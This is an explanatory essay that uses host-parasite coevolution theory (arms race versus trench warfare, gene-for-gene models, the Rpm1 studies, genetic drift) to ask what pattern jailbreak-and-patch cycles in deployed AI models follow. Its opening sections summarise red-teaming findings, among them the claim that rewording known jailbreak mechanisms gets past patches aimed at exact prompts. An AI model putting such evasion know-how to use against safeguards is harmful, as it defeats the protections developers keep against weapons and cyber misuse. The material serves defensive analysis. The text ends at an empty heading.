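# Jailbreaks and patches in deployed AI models: arms race or trench warfare, and can the speed of the cycle tell?

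## What is a jailbreak-patch cycle, and what are the two patterns it might follow?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. People find ways around these safeguards, the companies patch the gaps they know about, and people look for others.

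Biologists distinguish two patterns in similar contests between hosts and parasites. In an arms race, new variants keep replacing old ones. In trench warfare, the same variants persist on both sides while their numbers rise and fall. No published study seems to have tested which pattern jailbreaks follow. Applying these terms to AI models is therefore an analogy, and a loose one unless the terms have exact definitions in both biology and AI.

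### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A safeguard is anything that blocks misuse of a deployed model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for weaknesses, describes the usual kinds. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests. They also monitor conversations, often with a classifier (a separate program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden), to stop harmful answers before the user sees them. Some developers detect and ban malicious users, or watch for attacks spreading online and defend against those specifically.

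A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a forbidden category, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single request. How many requests count as "most" is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for the research organisation FAR.AI and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, four involving weapons and one involving cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute uses a looser wording, "across a range of malicious requests", and reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

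A patch is a change to a safeguard or model that stops a known jailbreak. The developer may retrain the model, adjust a classifier or tighten its account monitoring. The jailbreak-patch cycle applies only to models that the developer still hosts. Some companies publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), so anyone can download a copy. The UK AI Security Institute points out that nobody can patch jailbreaks in such a copy, because the defender no longer hosts it.

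A cycle begins when someone finds a jailbreak that works. That person may be a hobbyist, a criminal, an academic or a paid tester, which affects who else learns of it. A tester usually reports the jailbreak privately, a hobbyist may post it publicly, and a criminal has good reason to keep it secret. Timm and colleagues, for instance, sent full transcripts to the affected companies and published only shortened ones. The developer learns of the jailbreak from a report, a post or its own monitoring, works out how the input got through, and ships a patch that makes it fail, or fail more often. People who still want the forbidden help, or who earn money by looking for gaps, then try altered versions and new ideas until they find another jailbreak that works, which completes the cycle. Cycle speed is the number of completed cycles per unit of time.

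It is hard to say what counts as the next jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built theirs from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and calculated that these combine into more than 100 million distinct inputs. They avoided copying published prompts word for word because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. By their account, the underlying mechanism still works once someone rewords it. Someone logging exact wordings would therefore see one jailbreak replaced by another, while someone logging mechanisms over the same weeks might see no change.

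### Two patterns from biology

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and harms it. The word covers disease-causing bacteria, fungi and viruses as well as worms and ticks. Whether a parasite can infect a host depends partly on which versions of their genes, called alleles, each of them carries. For example, a plant may carry an allele that makes it resistant to a certain bacterium or one that leaves it susceptible, and the bacterium may or may not carry an allele that overcomes the resistance.

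An allele is a version of a gene, and its frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in a population. If 300 of 1,000 copies are the resistant version, that allele's frequency is 0.3. An allele reaches fixation when its frequency is 1, meaning no other versions remain. The population then has no variation in that gene until a mutation or a migrant introduces another version.

In *Spatial heterogeneity, frequency-dependent selection and polymorphism in host-parasite interactions*, Tellier and Brown (2011) define an arms race as a pattern in which one favourable allele after another spreads until the whole population carries it. Each allele lasts only a short while, and a sample would contain two alleles only if it were taken while one was replacing the other. They define trench warfare as a pattern in which natural selection maintains several alleles in both host and parasite for a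 very long time, so genetic variation is plentiful and old.

Selection usually favours whatever works best, but it can also preserve variety. Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, explain one way this happens. A parasite does best if it can infect the most common type of host, so rare types suffer less and multiply. Before a rare type can take over the population, the parasites able to infect it also multiply and reduce its numbers, so each type is the best adapted only for a time. Whether a real population cycles like this or goes through sweeps depends on factors such as how much resistance reduces a host's fitness in other ways, which gene-for-gene models of plant disease describe in detail.

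Real cases can fall between the two patterns. *Neutral genomic signatures of host-parasite coevolution* (2019) treats the arms race and trench warfare as the two ends of a continuum of cycles that differ in stability, amplitude and period. The period corresponds to cycle speed.

### The Rpm1 study

The term "trench warfare" comes from research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed related to mustard. Joy Bergelson, who led the work at the University of Chicago, said in UChicago Medicine's *Plants, pathogens engage in trench warfare* (1999) that biologists had accepted the arms race model because it was intuitive, and that nobody had tested it scientifically. In *Dynamics of disease resistance polymorphism at the Rpm1 locus of Arabidopsis*, Stahl, Dwyer and colleagues (1999) tested it on a single resistance gene.

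The gene, Rpm1, lets a plant recognise and resist *Pseudomonas* bacteria that carry either of two particular genes. Some plants have Rpm1 and others lack it. Plant populations hold a good deal of variety at their resistance genes, but on the arms-race account such mixtures should be rare and brief, because whichever version does better should soon spread through the whole population. The variety alone proves little, because any one sample might have been taken while one version was still replacing the other. Stahl and colleagues therefore needed to know how old the two versions were.

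A missing gene has no sequence to compare, so the researchers read the DNA next to its usual position, which plants with and without the gene both have. Small changes build up separately in the line that kept the gene and the line that lost it, so the number of differences between them can be used to estimate how long ago they split. There were many more differences than expected from an arms race. UChicago Medicine puts the split at roughly 9.8 million years ago.

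That age is evidence against repeated replacement, because if either version had reached fixation at any point in those millions of years, the other would have disappeared. If a later plant had then lost the gene again, the DNA around the new gap would be nearly identical to that of the resistant plants, and it is not. The Chicago group also compared Rpm1 in two closely related species and found that most of the differences were in stretches that don't affect how the protein works. If the gene had repeatedly adapted to a fast-changing bacterium, we would expect many changes in the protein.

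To explain how both versions could last, the group modelled a run of epidemics. The bacterium spreads and kills susceptible plants until the survivors are too few and too far apart to sustain it. Resistant plants then dominate, but with the bacterium gone, the susceptible ones recover until there are enough to feed another epidemic. This recovery makes sense only if Rpm1 puts a plant at a disadvantage when there is nothing to resist, which Bergelson's team had to assume in 1999. The case against the arms race rested on the age of the alleles, not on how quickly the epidemics recurred.

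*Parallel Loss-of-Function at the RPM1 Bacterial Resistance Locus in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Rose, Atwell and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence that Rpm1 puts plants at a disadvantage, as had been assumed, but complicates much of the rest of the earlier account. Rose and colleagues tested 89 plant lines from the United Kingdom and 92 from around the world. Of the British lines, 63% were susceptible, but only a quarter of those had the known deletion. Many of the others still had Rpm1 in a broken form. Rose and colleagues found four separate mutations that broke the gene, all younger than the deletion. One of them appeared in 13 lines, some from Europe and some from North America. They also found that most of the neighbouring DNA used in 1999 belongs to another gene, under selection of its own, which may explain some of the differences that had seemed to show great age.

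Rose and colleagues concluded that a strict balance between two alleles does not describe Rpm1. New losses of the gene keep arising, which a model of two ancient alleles alternating in frequency does not account for. The pattern still doesn't fit an arms race, since resistant plants and several kinds of susceptible plant continue to coexist. The evidence is also limited to the plant, because the two bacterial genes that Rpm1 detects show no comparable variety. Bacteria in the laboratory can do without those genes, so coevolution with them may not be what maintains the variety in the plant. *Evolution of Disease Response Genes in Loblolly Pine* (2010) counts studies of two other *Arabidopsis* resistance genes, Rps2 and Rps5, as evidence for trench warfare, while noting that researchers have reported both patterns in flowering plants.

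### One vocabulary, several meanings

The term "Red Queen" is common in this literature and causes a good deal of confusion. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen took it in 1973 from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) recounts that he wanted to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction appears not to depend on how long it has existed. He proposed that each species must keep adapting to its evolving enemies, and on average gains nothing by it. This leaves open whether the variants on each side are new every time or recur.

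Later authors have used the name "Red Queen" in different ways. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* (2005) equates it with an endless arms race, in which each species develops stronger and stronger traits. Bonachela and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, note that this was the early reading and that biologists now apply the name to back-and-forth cycles too. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* (2014) treats the two as opposites, using "arms race" for successive fixation and "Red Queen" for cycling. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, also keep the name for cycling, which they call "fluctuating selection" as well. Brockhurst and colleagues apply the name to all of these dynamics, including both cycling and escalation. A sentence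 such as "the system shows Red Queen dynamics" can therefore mean escalation or its opposite, cycling, so the plainer terms "arms race" and "trench warfare" are safer.

The terms "arms race" and "trench warfare" are not always used in the same way. *Bioinformatic Detection of Positive Selection Pressure in Plant Pathogens* (2020) uses "trench warfare" for a contest between two large pools of fast-changing genes, one in the plant population and one in the pathogen. In that usage, an arms race is a duel between two particular genes, and quick turnover is a sign of trench warfare, which is nearly the opposite of what Stahl and colleagues meant.

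The term "arms race" causes more confusion because it tends to combine three properties: replacement, where a new variant overtakes the old one as the most common; loss, where the old variant disappears from the population; and escalation, where the range or strength of attacks and defences increases lastingly. Fixation combines replacement with loss but does not imply escalation. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, notes that an arms race is hard to define precisely. His own summary shows the difficulty, because it describes continual improvement on both sides as the result of one genotype replacing another, although replacement does not imply improvement.

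In what Brockhurst and colleagues call a chase, a host can evade its parasite in many different ways, so it can change in any direction, and the parasite follows. New variants sweep through both populations and the old ones vanish, but neither side necessarily ends up stronger. They give the example of crossbills, birds that eat the seeds of lodgepole pines, where the shape of the cones and the shape of the bills keep changing in response to each other.

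Escalation can also occur without earlier variants dying out. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, review experiments on bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. In one pattern, "leapfrog" dynamics, the most successful phages can infect more and more kinds of bacteria, and the most successful bacteria resist more and more phages, as in an escalating arms race. But the early variants survive, and occasionally a rare one with a useful trait displaces the dominant strain.

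| Pattern | Does a new variant take over? | Do old variants disappear? | Is there a lasting gain in range or strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race in most plant-disease models | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Arms race in most bacteria-phage studies | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Chase | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Leapfrog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trench warfare | No, old ones take turns | No | No |

The meaning of "arms race" differs roughly by field. Plant-disease researchers such as Tellier and Brown define it by repeated fixation. Researchers who study bacteria and phages usually mean that resistance and infectivity broaden, with each new type able to do what its predecessor did and more. However, *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* (2007), which belongs to the plant-disease tradition, describes an "escalatory arms race" that the costs of resistance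 can halt. Defining an arms race by repeated fixation lets a person check for one without first deciding how to measure strength. Escalation is then a separate question with its own evidence.

A contest does not always keep to one pattern. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, that escalated against a phage for a long time in the laboratory. Resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness, which held them back, and the two sides began cycling instead. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, the same pair cycled from the beginning. Buckingham and Ashby warn that someone who sees only part of a cycle may mistake it for steady movement in one direction. This is a real danger with jailbreaks, whose history goes back only a few years.

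The answer can also depend on the level of detail. *Type III Effector Diversification via Both Pathoadaptation and Horizontal Transfer* (2006) found strong signs of selection for new versions of one bacterial gene, which fits an arms race, and extensive variety across its wider gene family, which fits trench warfare. Both may be correct at their own scale. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, since exact wordings may appear and disappear while the mechanisms behind them remain. Anyone who claims that jailbreaks follow one pattern or the other therefore has to state whether they are counting wordings or mechanisms.

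### What depends on the answer for defenders

Safeguards make a model more expensive to run and sometimes block people with legitimate questions. For that second reason, the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a category of misuse with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend against. A developer would therefore like to know which old defences it can retire. Biology offers some guidance, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI models.

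If old jailbreaks have died out and the new ones work by other means, the patches against the old ones no longer do anything and can be removed. Under trench warfare, removing them would be a mistake, because the old jailbreaks persist in small numbers and would spread again, much as a plant disease does when susceptible plants recover. It can also be a mistake in an arms race. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2025) describes one in which the evolved phages gained new abilities but can still infect the ancestral bacteria, so a defender that removes an old defence lets the newest attackers succeed by the old method. Seeing new jailbreaks replace old ones is therefore a poor reason by itself to remove a patch. The developer also needs evidence that the old attacks are gone and that the new ones do not contain them.

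How easily a lost defence can return depends on how it was lost. Rose and colleagues observe that a plant that has lost the whole Rpm1 gene is very unlikely to regain it, whereas a gene with one small fault may be a single mutation away from working again. A developer's equivalent of the small fault would be to switch off an old classifier but keep it stored.

The patterns also differ in whether a developer's effort produces lasting gains. In a chase or in trench warfare, a developer that works hard stays roughly where it is. In escalation, it can make lasting gains, at least against attackers who cannot keep up. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards push attackers toward increasingly complex jailbreaks. This fits the results of UK AI Security Institute tests on two leading systems,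 released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to devise a new universal jailbreak for the later one. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. However, these are only two systems in one of the best-defended categories, and gains there may not extend to others. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many as before, or more.

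A defender may gain time even without a lasting advantage. The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so somebody will eventually offer that ability without safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and most widely used models delay the point when misuse becomes cheap and easy. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen their rules and others can put the same abilities to good use.

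## What decides which pattern a host and its parasite follow?

Most of what researchers know about the causes of arms races and trench warfare comes from mathematical models, where they can change one condition at a time. The standard one for plant diseases is the gene-for-gene model. In this model, coevolution soon stops if resistance and infectivity carry no fitness penalty, but such penalties alone don't determine which pattern follows. The pattern depends largely on whether a variant becomes less fit as its own frequency rises, and on how large the populations are.

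### The gene-for-gene model

*Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size* (Song, Gokhale and colleagues, 2015) credits the model to the plant pathologist Harold Flor, who proposed it to describe disease resistance in plants. Flax and the fungus that causes flax rust are one real case, according to *Inference of coevolutionary dynamics and parameters from host and parasite polymorphism data* (Märkle and Tellier, 2020).

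In the simplest version, one gene in the host and one in the parasite settle whether an attack succeeds. A plant is either resistant or susceptible, and a parasite is either infective or non-infective. A resistant plant recognises a non-infective parasite and stops it. The other three combinations all end in disease, so an infective parasite can attack any plant. (Plant pathologists usually call infective parasites "virulent".)

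If infectivity were free, infective parasites would take over and resistance would be useless. The model therefore includes costs, measured as fractions of fitness, which here means how many offspring an individual leaves compared with one that has no handicap. In *Spatial heterogeneity, frequency-dependent selection and polymorphism in host-parasite interactions*, Tellier and Brown use four:

- u is the cost of resistance, which a resistant plant pays whether or not anything attacks it.
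- b is the cost of infectivity, which an infective parasite pays on every plant.
- s is the cost of disease to a plant.
- c is the cost to a non-infective parasite of attacking a resistant plant. It is usually close to 1, because the attack usually fails, and a lower value represents partial resistance.

The fitness of each side in each kind of encounter is then as follows.

| | A non-infective parasite attacks | An infective parasite attacks |
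|---|---|---|
| Resistant host | Host: 1 − u. Parasite: 1 − c | Host: (1 − u)(1 − s). Parasite: 1 − b |
| Susceptible host | Host: 1 − s. Parasite: 1 | Host: 1 − s. Parasite: 1 − b |

Each plant meets one randomly chosen parasite per generation, host and parasite generations are synchronized, and both populations are so large that chance has no effect. Let R be the share of hosts that are resistant and a the share of parasites that are infective. A resistant plant meets an infective parasite with probability a, so its average fitness is (1 − u)(1 − sa). A susceptible plant gets the disease from either type of parasite and has fitness 1 − s. An infective parasite has fitness 1 − b, and a non-infective one has 1 − cR, because a share R of the plants it meets are resistant.

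Suppose u = b = 0.05, s = 0.3 and c = 1. When half of the parasites are infective, a resistant plant has a fitness of about 0.81 and a susceptible one 0.70, so resistance spreads. When all the parasites are infective, the resistant plant's fitness falls to about 0.67, and resistance declines because it slightly lowers the plant's fitness and no longer protects it.

Märkle and Tellier divide the resulting cycle into four phases. First, resistant hosts become more common while infective parasites are rare. Infective parasites then spread very quickly, until almost all parasites are infective. Next, resistant hosts decline because resistance lowers their fitness. Once resistant hosts are rare, non-infective parasites recover because infectivity lowers the fitness of their competitors.

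This is indirect frequency dependence, in which a variant's success depends on how common the opponent's variants are. The fitness of a resistant host depends on a, and the fitness of a non-infective parasite depends on R. Under direct frequency dependence, resistance would become less useful as resistant hosts themselves became more common. The formulas above do not include direct frequency dependence, because R does not appear in the fitness of either type of host and a does not appear in the fitness of either type of parasite.

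### The balance point

The shares stop changing when both types of host do equally well and both types of parasite do equally well. For the parasites, this means 1 − b = 1 − cR, which gives R* = b/c, where the asterisk marks the value at balance. For the hosts, it means (1 − u)(1 − sa) = 1 − s, which gives a* = (s − u)/(s(1 − u)). With the numbers above, 5% of hosts are resistant at balance (R* = 0.05) and about 88% of parasites can overcome resistance (a* ≈ 0.88).

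Each side's costs determine the shares on the other side. If the cost of resistance, u, doubles to 0.1, the share of resistant hosts, R*, stays at 0.05 because u does not appear in its formula. The share of infective parasites, a*, drops to about 0.74, because resistance must work more often to offset its higher cost, and that requires fewer infective parasites.

A balance with both variants on both sides exists only if s is greater than u and c is greater than b. If resistance reduces a host's fitness more than the disease does, susceptible hosts always take over, as Märkle and Tellier point out. If u and b are both zero, the formulas give R* = 0 and a* = 1, so each side has only one variant at the balance point.

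The formula for R* also gives a rough check on a real case. Of Rose and colleagues' British *Arabidopsis* lines, 37% were resistant at Rpm1. With c = 1, a balance at 37% would require an infectivity cost of 0.37. Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan (2013), in *Speed of adaptation and genomic footprints of host-parasite coevolution under arms race*, regard costs below 0.05 as realistic. The sampled population may not have been at balance, but the gap between the required and realistic costs fits the suspicion that coevolution with those two bacterial genes does not maintain the variety at Rpm1.

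### Why costs alone do not preserve both variants

A population exactly at the balance point would stay there, but real populations are always slightly off, so the pattern depends on whether a small deviation shrinks or grows. The calculation below is derived from the fitness formulas and is not a published result, though it agrees with Tellier and Brown's finding that the balance point in this model is unstable.

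It is easiest to work in log-odds. The log-odds of resistance are ln(R/(1 − R)), and those of infectivity are ln(a/(1 − a)). In each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible hosts by the ratio of their fitnesses, so it adds the logarithm of the fitness ratio to the log-odds:

- Hosts: new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[(1 − u)(1 − sa)/(1 − s)]
- Parasites: new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[(1 − b)/(1 − cR)]

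Let x be a small deviation of the hosts' log-odds from balance, and y a small deviation of the parasites'. If both sides change at the same moment, each responding to the other's old share, the two equations become approximately:

- next x = x − Ay
- next y = y + Bx

Here A = s·a*(1 − a*)/(1 − s·a*) and B = c·R*(1 − R*)/(1 − c·R*). A measures how strongly a surplus of infective parasites lowers resistance, and B measures how strongly a surplus of resistant hosts raises infectivity. In matrix form, the system is [[1, −A], [B, 1]]. The two 1s mean that each side's deviation carries over to the next generation unchanged, apart from the other side's effect on it.

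The quantity Bx² + Ay² measures the squared distance of the swings from balance. In the next generation it becomes B(x − Ay)² + A(y + Bx)². The xy terms cancel, leaving (1 + AB)(Bx² + Ay²), so the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + AB every generation. The eigenvalues of the matrix, which describe how it stretches and rotates a deviation, give the same answer. They are 1 ± i√(AB), and their squared size is 1 + AB.

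Both A and B are positive whenever the balance point exists, so the swings grow whatever the costs are. In the worked example, A is about 0.044 and B is 0.05, so AB is about 0.0022. The swings widen by only about 0.1% per generation, and a small swing takes roughly 630 generations to double. But nothing in the model stops this growth, and Tellier and Brown conclude that any deviation from the balance point eventually leads to fixation in both host and parasite, which makes the outcome an arms race. Costs are necessary for the cycle, but they only set where the balance point is.

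Now suppose that resistance also becomes less useful as more hosts have it. The host equation gains a direct term, D:

- next x = (1 − D)x − Ay

The matrix is now [[1 − D, −A], [B, 1]], and the squared size of its eigenvalues is 1 + AB − D as long as the system still swings. The swings shrink once D exceeds AB. In the example, D has to be above 0.0022, which means that a rise in the share of resistant hosts from 5% to about 12.5% has to reduce their relative fitness by only about 0.2%. If D is above about 0.09, the population returns to balance without swinging at all. Only an implausibly large D, above about 2, would make the population overshoot so far that the balance became unstable again. A direct term on the parasite's side works equally well.

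The exact threshold depends on the assumption that both sides change at the same moment. If the parasites respond to the hosts' new share instead of the old one, the same calculation without D gives a factor of exactly 1, so the swings stay the same size. Any D above zero makes them shrink. Song and colleagues also found cycles of constant size in a model where both sides change continuously. Such cycles are not stable trench warfare, because nothing returns the population to its earlier cycle after a disturbance, and a series of disturbances can carry it to fixation.

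Anyone who wants to apply the model elsewhere, including to jailbreaks, therefore has to look for direct frequency dependence as well as for costs.

### Where direct frequency dependence comes from

Many parasites go through several generations while their host goes through one. Tellier and Brown (2008), in *The Relationship of Host-Mediated Induced Resistance to Polymorphism in Gene-for-Gene Relationships*, state that this produces direct frequency dependence when parasites often reinfect the plant on which they were born (auto-infection).

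Märkle and Tellier's model shows how this works, using two rounds of infection per season. A plant that catches the disease in the first round stays diseased in the second. A resistant plant that stopped a non-infective parasite in the first round meets another parasite in the second. If that one is infective, the plant loses half as much fitness as it would have lost from an earlier infection. Non-infective parasites that land on resistant plants leave no offspring, so the more resistant plants there are, the larger the infective share in the second round. This raises the risk of infection for resistant plants within the same season.

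Suppose that half of the parasites are infective at the start, with the same costs as before. If 5% of the plants are resistant, Märkle and Tellier's equations put the infective share at 50% in the second round. If half of the plants are resistant, the share is 66%, and the fitness advantage of resistant plants over susceptible ones falls from about 10% to about 9%. This effect is modest, but the direct term doesn't have to be large. Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan report that with 95% auto-infection and costs of resistance and infectivity of 0.05 (u = b = 0.05), the balance is stable for any disease cost between 0.05 and 0.55. The worked example, which has the same u and b and a disease cost of 0.3, is unstable with one parasite generation per season and stable with two.

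Spatial structure can have a similar effect when two fields exchange seeds or spores and resistance does better in one field than in the other. As resistant plants become more common in the first field, more of their seeds leave it and the seeds arriving from the second field dilute them more, so the net growth of resistance there slows. Tellier and Brown's 2011 analysis found that migration stabilises the system only if the fields differ in their costs, and that differences in the costs of resistance and infectivity help more than differences in the cost of disease. With many fields, both variants can persist even if some fields have no costs of resistance or infectivity.

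Another way to see this, from the same analysis, is that the costs determine how quickly the shares swing, so isolated fields with different costs would swing out of step. When migration connects them, each field disturbs the other's rhythm, and the swings in both die down.

Longer life cycles can help too. *Host-parasite coevolution*, a summary of research by Tellier's group at the Technical University of Munich, lists seed banks (seeds that lie in the soil for years before they sprout) and perennial growth among the traits that promote direct frequency dependence. Old seeds act roughly like migrants from the past. They bring back the mix of variants from earlier years, which dilutes whichever variant has recently become common.

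Epidemics are a less certain source of stability. In the basic model, every plant meets a parasite in every generation, however many resistant plants there are. But in the epidemic cycle the Chicago group proposed for Rpm1, resistance becomes less useful as it spreads, because there is less disease to resist. Frank (1993), in *Coevolutionary genetics of plants and pathogens*, likewise found that stability depended mainly on demographic conditions, such as how fast the pathogen can multiply, and less on the costs of resistance and infectivity.

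But changing population sizes do not stabilise the contest by themselves. In Song and colleagues' version with changing population sizes, the growth of each host type depends on the number of parasites and never on the number of hosts. With no direct term, the swings near the balance point neither grow nor die down. An epidemic stabilises the contest only if the amount of disease responds to the hosts quickly enough to affect the same generation, or if something else, such as crowding, makes a common host type do worse.

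Mutation also pulls a population away from fixation, because more copies mutate from the common variant to the rare one than the other way. But the pull is weak. If one copy in 100,000 mutates each way per generation, the rate Märkle and Tellier use, mutation on both sides together supplies only about an eighth of the direct term needed to stabilise the balance in the worked example.

### Chance in finite populations

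In a population of limited size, the share of each allele also changes by chance, called genetic drift, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. With 1,000 hosts and R* = 0.05, about 50 are resistant, and drift typically changes that number by about 7 in one generation. With 10,000 hosts, about 500 are resistant and the typical change is about 22, a much smaller proportion. Selection towards the balance point may undo well under 1% of such a deviation per generation, so a series of chance declines can eliminate the resistant hosts before selection restores their numbers.

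Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan measured how much this matters by adding drift and mutation to two gene-for-gene models. One has a single parasite generation per host generation and an unstable balance point. The other has two parasite generations per host generation and a balance point that is stable over a wide range of costs. They ran both models for 10,000 host generations, with costs of resistance and infectivity from 0 to 0.3 and disease costs from 0.01 to 0.6, and averaged the results over 100 runs with different starting shares. They compared populations of 1,000 and 10,000, adjusting the mutation rate so that the same number of new mutants appeared in each and any differences between the two sizes came from drift.

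The model with two parasite generations showed trench warfare in only a small part of the range where its balance point was stable, whereas infinite-population theory predicts it throughout that range. In populations of 1,000, drift kept fixing alleles. In populations of 10,000, both variants persisted in both host and parasite only when the costs of resistance and infectivity were intermediate to high and the cost of disease was low to intermediate. The researchers found no trench warfare below a cost of about 0.05, where they think most real costs lie.

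The way they counted may explain part of that last result. Frequent mutation can keep an allele from disappearing completely, so they recorded how often each allele was within 5% of fixation or extinction. But the share of resistant hosts at balance is roughly equal to b, so when b is below 0.05, a population at its balance point would fall inside that margin. Some of the low-cost cases may therefore be stable mixtures with very few resistant hosts, although in small populations such mixtures are also the easiest for drift to destroy.

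Drift does not affect all variants equally. Resistant hosts are usually the rarest type at balance, so they are the most likely to disappear. In the simulations, resistance reached fixation only in small populations, while infectivity did so under a wide range of conditions. Non-infective parasites become rarer when disease does more harm to hosts. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example, a* rises from 0.88 to about 0.96, and fewer than one parasite in twenty is non-infective. Using a similar model with two parasite generations, Märkle and Tellier found that severe disease turned trench warfare into an arms race, however much fitness was lost to resistance and infectivity.

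The 2013 paper interprets its simulations inconsistently. Its discussion calls a stable balance point "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition" for trench warfare, but it cannot be sufficient if drift fixes alleles in most of the range where the balance point is stable. The paper's abstract also contradicts the claim, concluding that a stable mixture in the infinite-population model does not imply long-term trench warfare of the kind that leaves a mark on genes. According to the abstract of the journal version, Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan (2014), which has the same title, infinite-population models do not reliably predict the genetic traces of coevolution. Märkle and Tellier's later wording fits the simulations better. They described direct frequency dependence as necessary for trench warfare (with one alternative, an advantage for individuals with two different copies of a gene)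 but not always sufficient.

Drift can also sustain cycling. In an infinite population with a stable balance point, both variants persist, but their shares swing less and less and eventually stop changing. Tellier and colleagues explain that in the gene-for-gene model, drift and mutation repeatedly push the shares away from a stable balance, which sustains the cycling usually associated with trench warfare. Moderate drift keeps the shares rising and falling, but too much removes one of the variants. The same host and parasite, with the same fitness penalties, may therefore go through an arms race in a small population and trench warfare in a large one.

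Changing population sizes increase the risk of fixation. *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen* (Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues, 2013) models hosts and parasites that drive each other's numbers up and down, as predators and prey do, and includes the effects of chance. In the model, alleles quickly reached fixation and the cycles collapsed. When a population shrinks, a rare allele may be left with only a handful of copies, which chance can eliminate. Gokhale and colleagues argue that long-lasting cycles are unlikely in nature for this reason, and that earlier models found them because they assumed infinite or constant populations. The model does not show how far the stabilising processes described above would offset this effect.

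More parasite generations per season make a stable balance more likely in an infinite population, but in a finite one each extra generation also puts the parasite through another round of drift. Tellier and colleagues tested only two generations per season and note that nobody had established which effect would be stronger with more.

### Several genes and matching alleles

Real contests often involve more than one gene on each side. According to Tellier and colleagues, adding genes to their two models does not change whether the balance point is stable in an infinite population. In a finite population, adding genes increases the effect of chance because the population is divided among more variants.

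Several genes can also produce patterns that one gene cannot. *Epistatic Interactions Alter Dynamics of Multilocus Gene-for-Gene Coevolution* describes simulations by Fenton and Brockhurst with up to five resistance genes in the host and five infectivity genes in the parasite. When each gene reduced fitness only slightly, hosts accumulated resistance genes and parasites accumulated infectivity genes until both abruptly lost them and began again. When infectivity genes reduced fitness a lot, the simulation could settle into a state where parasites had no infectivity genes and every host had one or two resistance genes. When resistance genes reduced fitness very severely, hosts ended up with no resistance genes and parasites with no infectivity genes.

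When each extra infectivity gene reduced the parasite's fitness by more than the last, cycles occurred under a wider range of conditions, and some of them became chaotic. Changing how the host's fitness losses added up had little effect. Fenton and Brockhurst suggest that this is partly because the gene-for-gene model gives parasites an advantage, since one type of parasite can infect every type of host.

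The matching-allele model removes that advantage, because a parasite can infect only hosts that carry the corresponding allele. Each parasite type therefore succeeds against one host type and fails against the other. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* explains that several host types can then persist even if resistance does not otherwise reduce a host's fitness, because every type resists some parasites and is susceptible to others. The study found little sign that resisting a bacterial parasite reduced the fitness of the water flea *Daphnia magna* in other ways, and it found that infection depended strongly on which host type met which parasite type. Both findings favour the matching-allele model for this host and parasite.

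The matching-allele model does not need costs, but that does not make its balance point stable. With one gene and both sides changing at the same moment, the model has the same kind of matrix as before, with 1s on the diagonal, so small swings around the balance point grow. These swings need not end in fixation. Tellier and colleagues note that indirect frequency dependence alone can produce stable limit cycles in matching-allele models, meaning that the swings settle at a fixed size and continue.

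With several genes, the result can depend on how the model times changes in host and parasite. Kouyos, Salathé and Bonhoeffer (2007), in *The Red Queen and the persistence of linkage-disequilibrium oscillations*, studied a matching-allele model in which the combinations of alleles that occur together rise and fall. These swings usually persisted in the standard version, where host and parasite change simultaneously. When the two sides took turns or changed continuously, the swings died down, and mutation and the reshuffling of genes between individuals sped up the decline. Adding drift in the host population kept the swings going indefinitely, and they were larger in smaller populations.

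## Does cycle speed reveal the pattern in host-parasite theory?

In gene-for-gene models, cycle speed usually doesn't show whether a host and its parasite are in an arms race or in trench warfare. In simulations, the two had similar speeds under most conditions. Biologists had expected trench warfare to be faster because it uses variants that already exist, while an arms race depends on new ones. Waiting for new variants does slow an arms race, but the wait is shorter when mutation supplies them more often, so an arms race can be slow or fast.

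### Why biologists expected trench warfare to be faster

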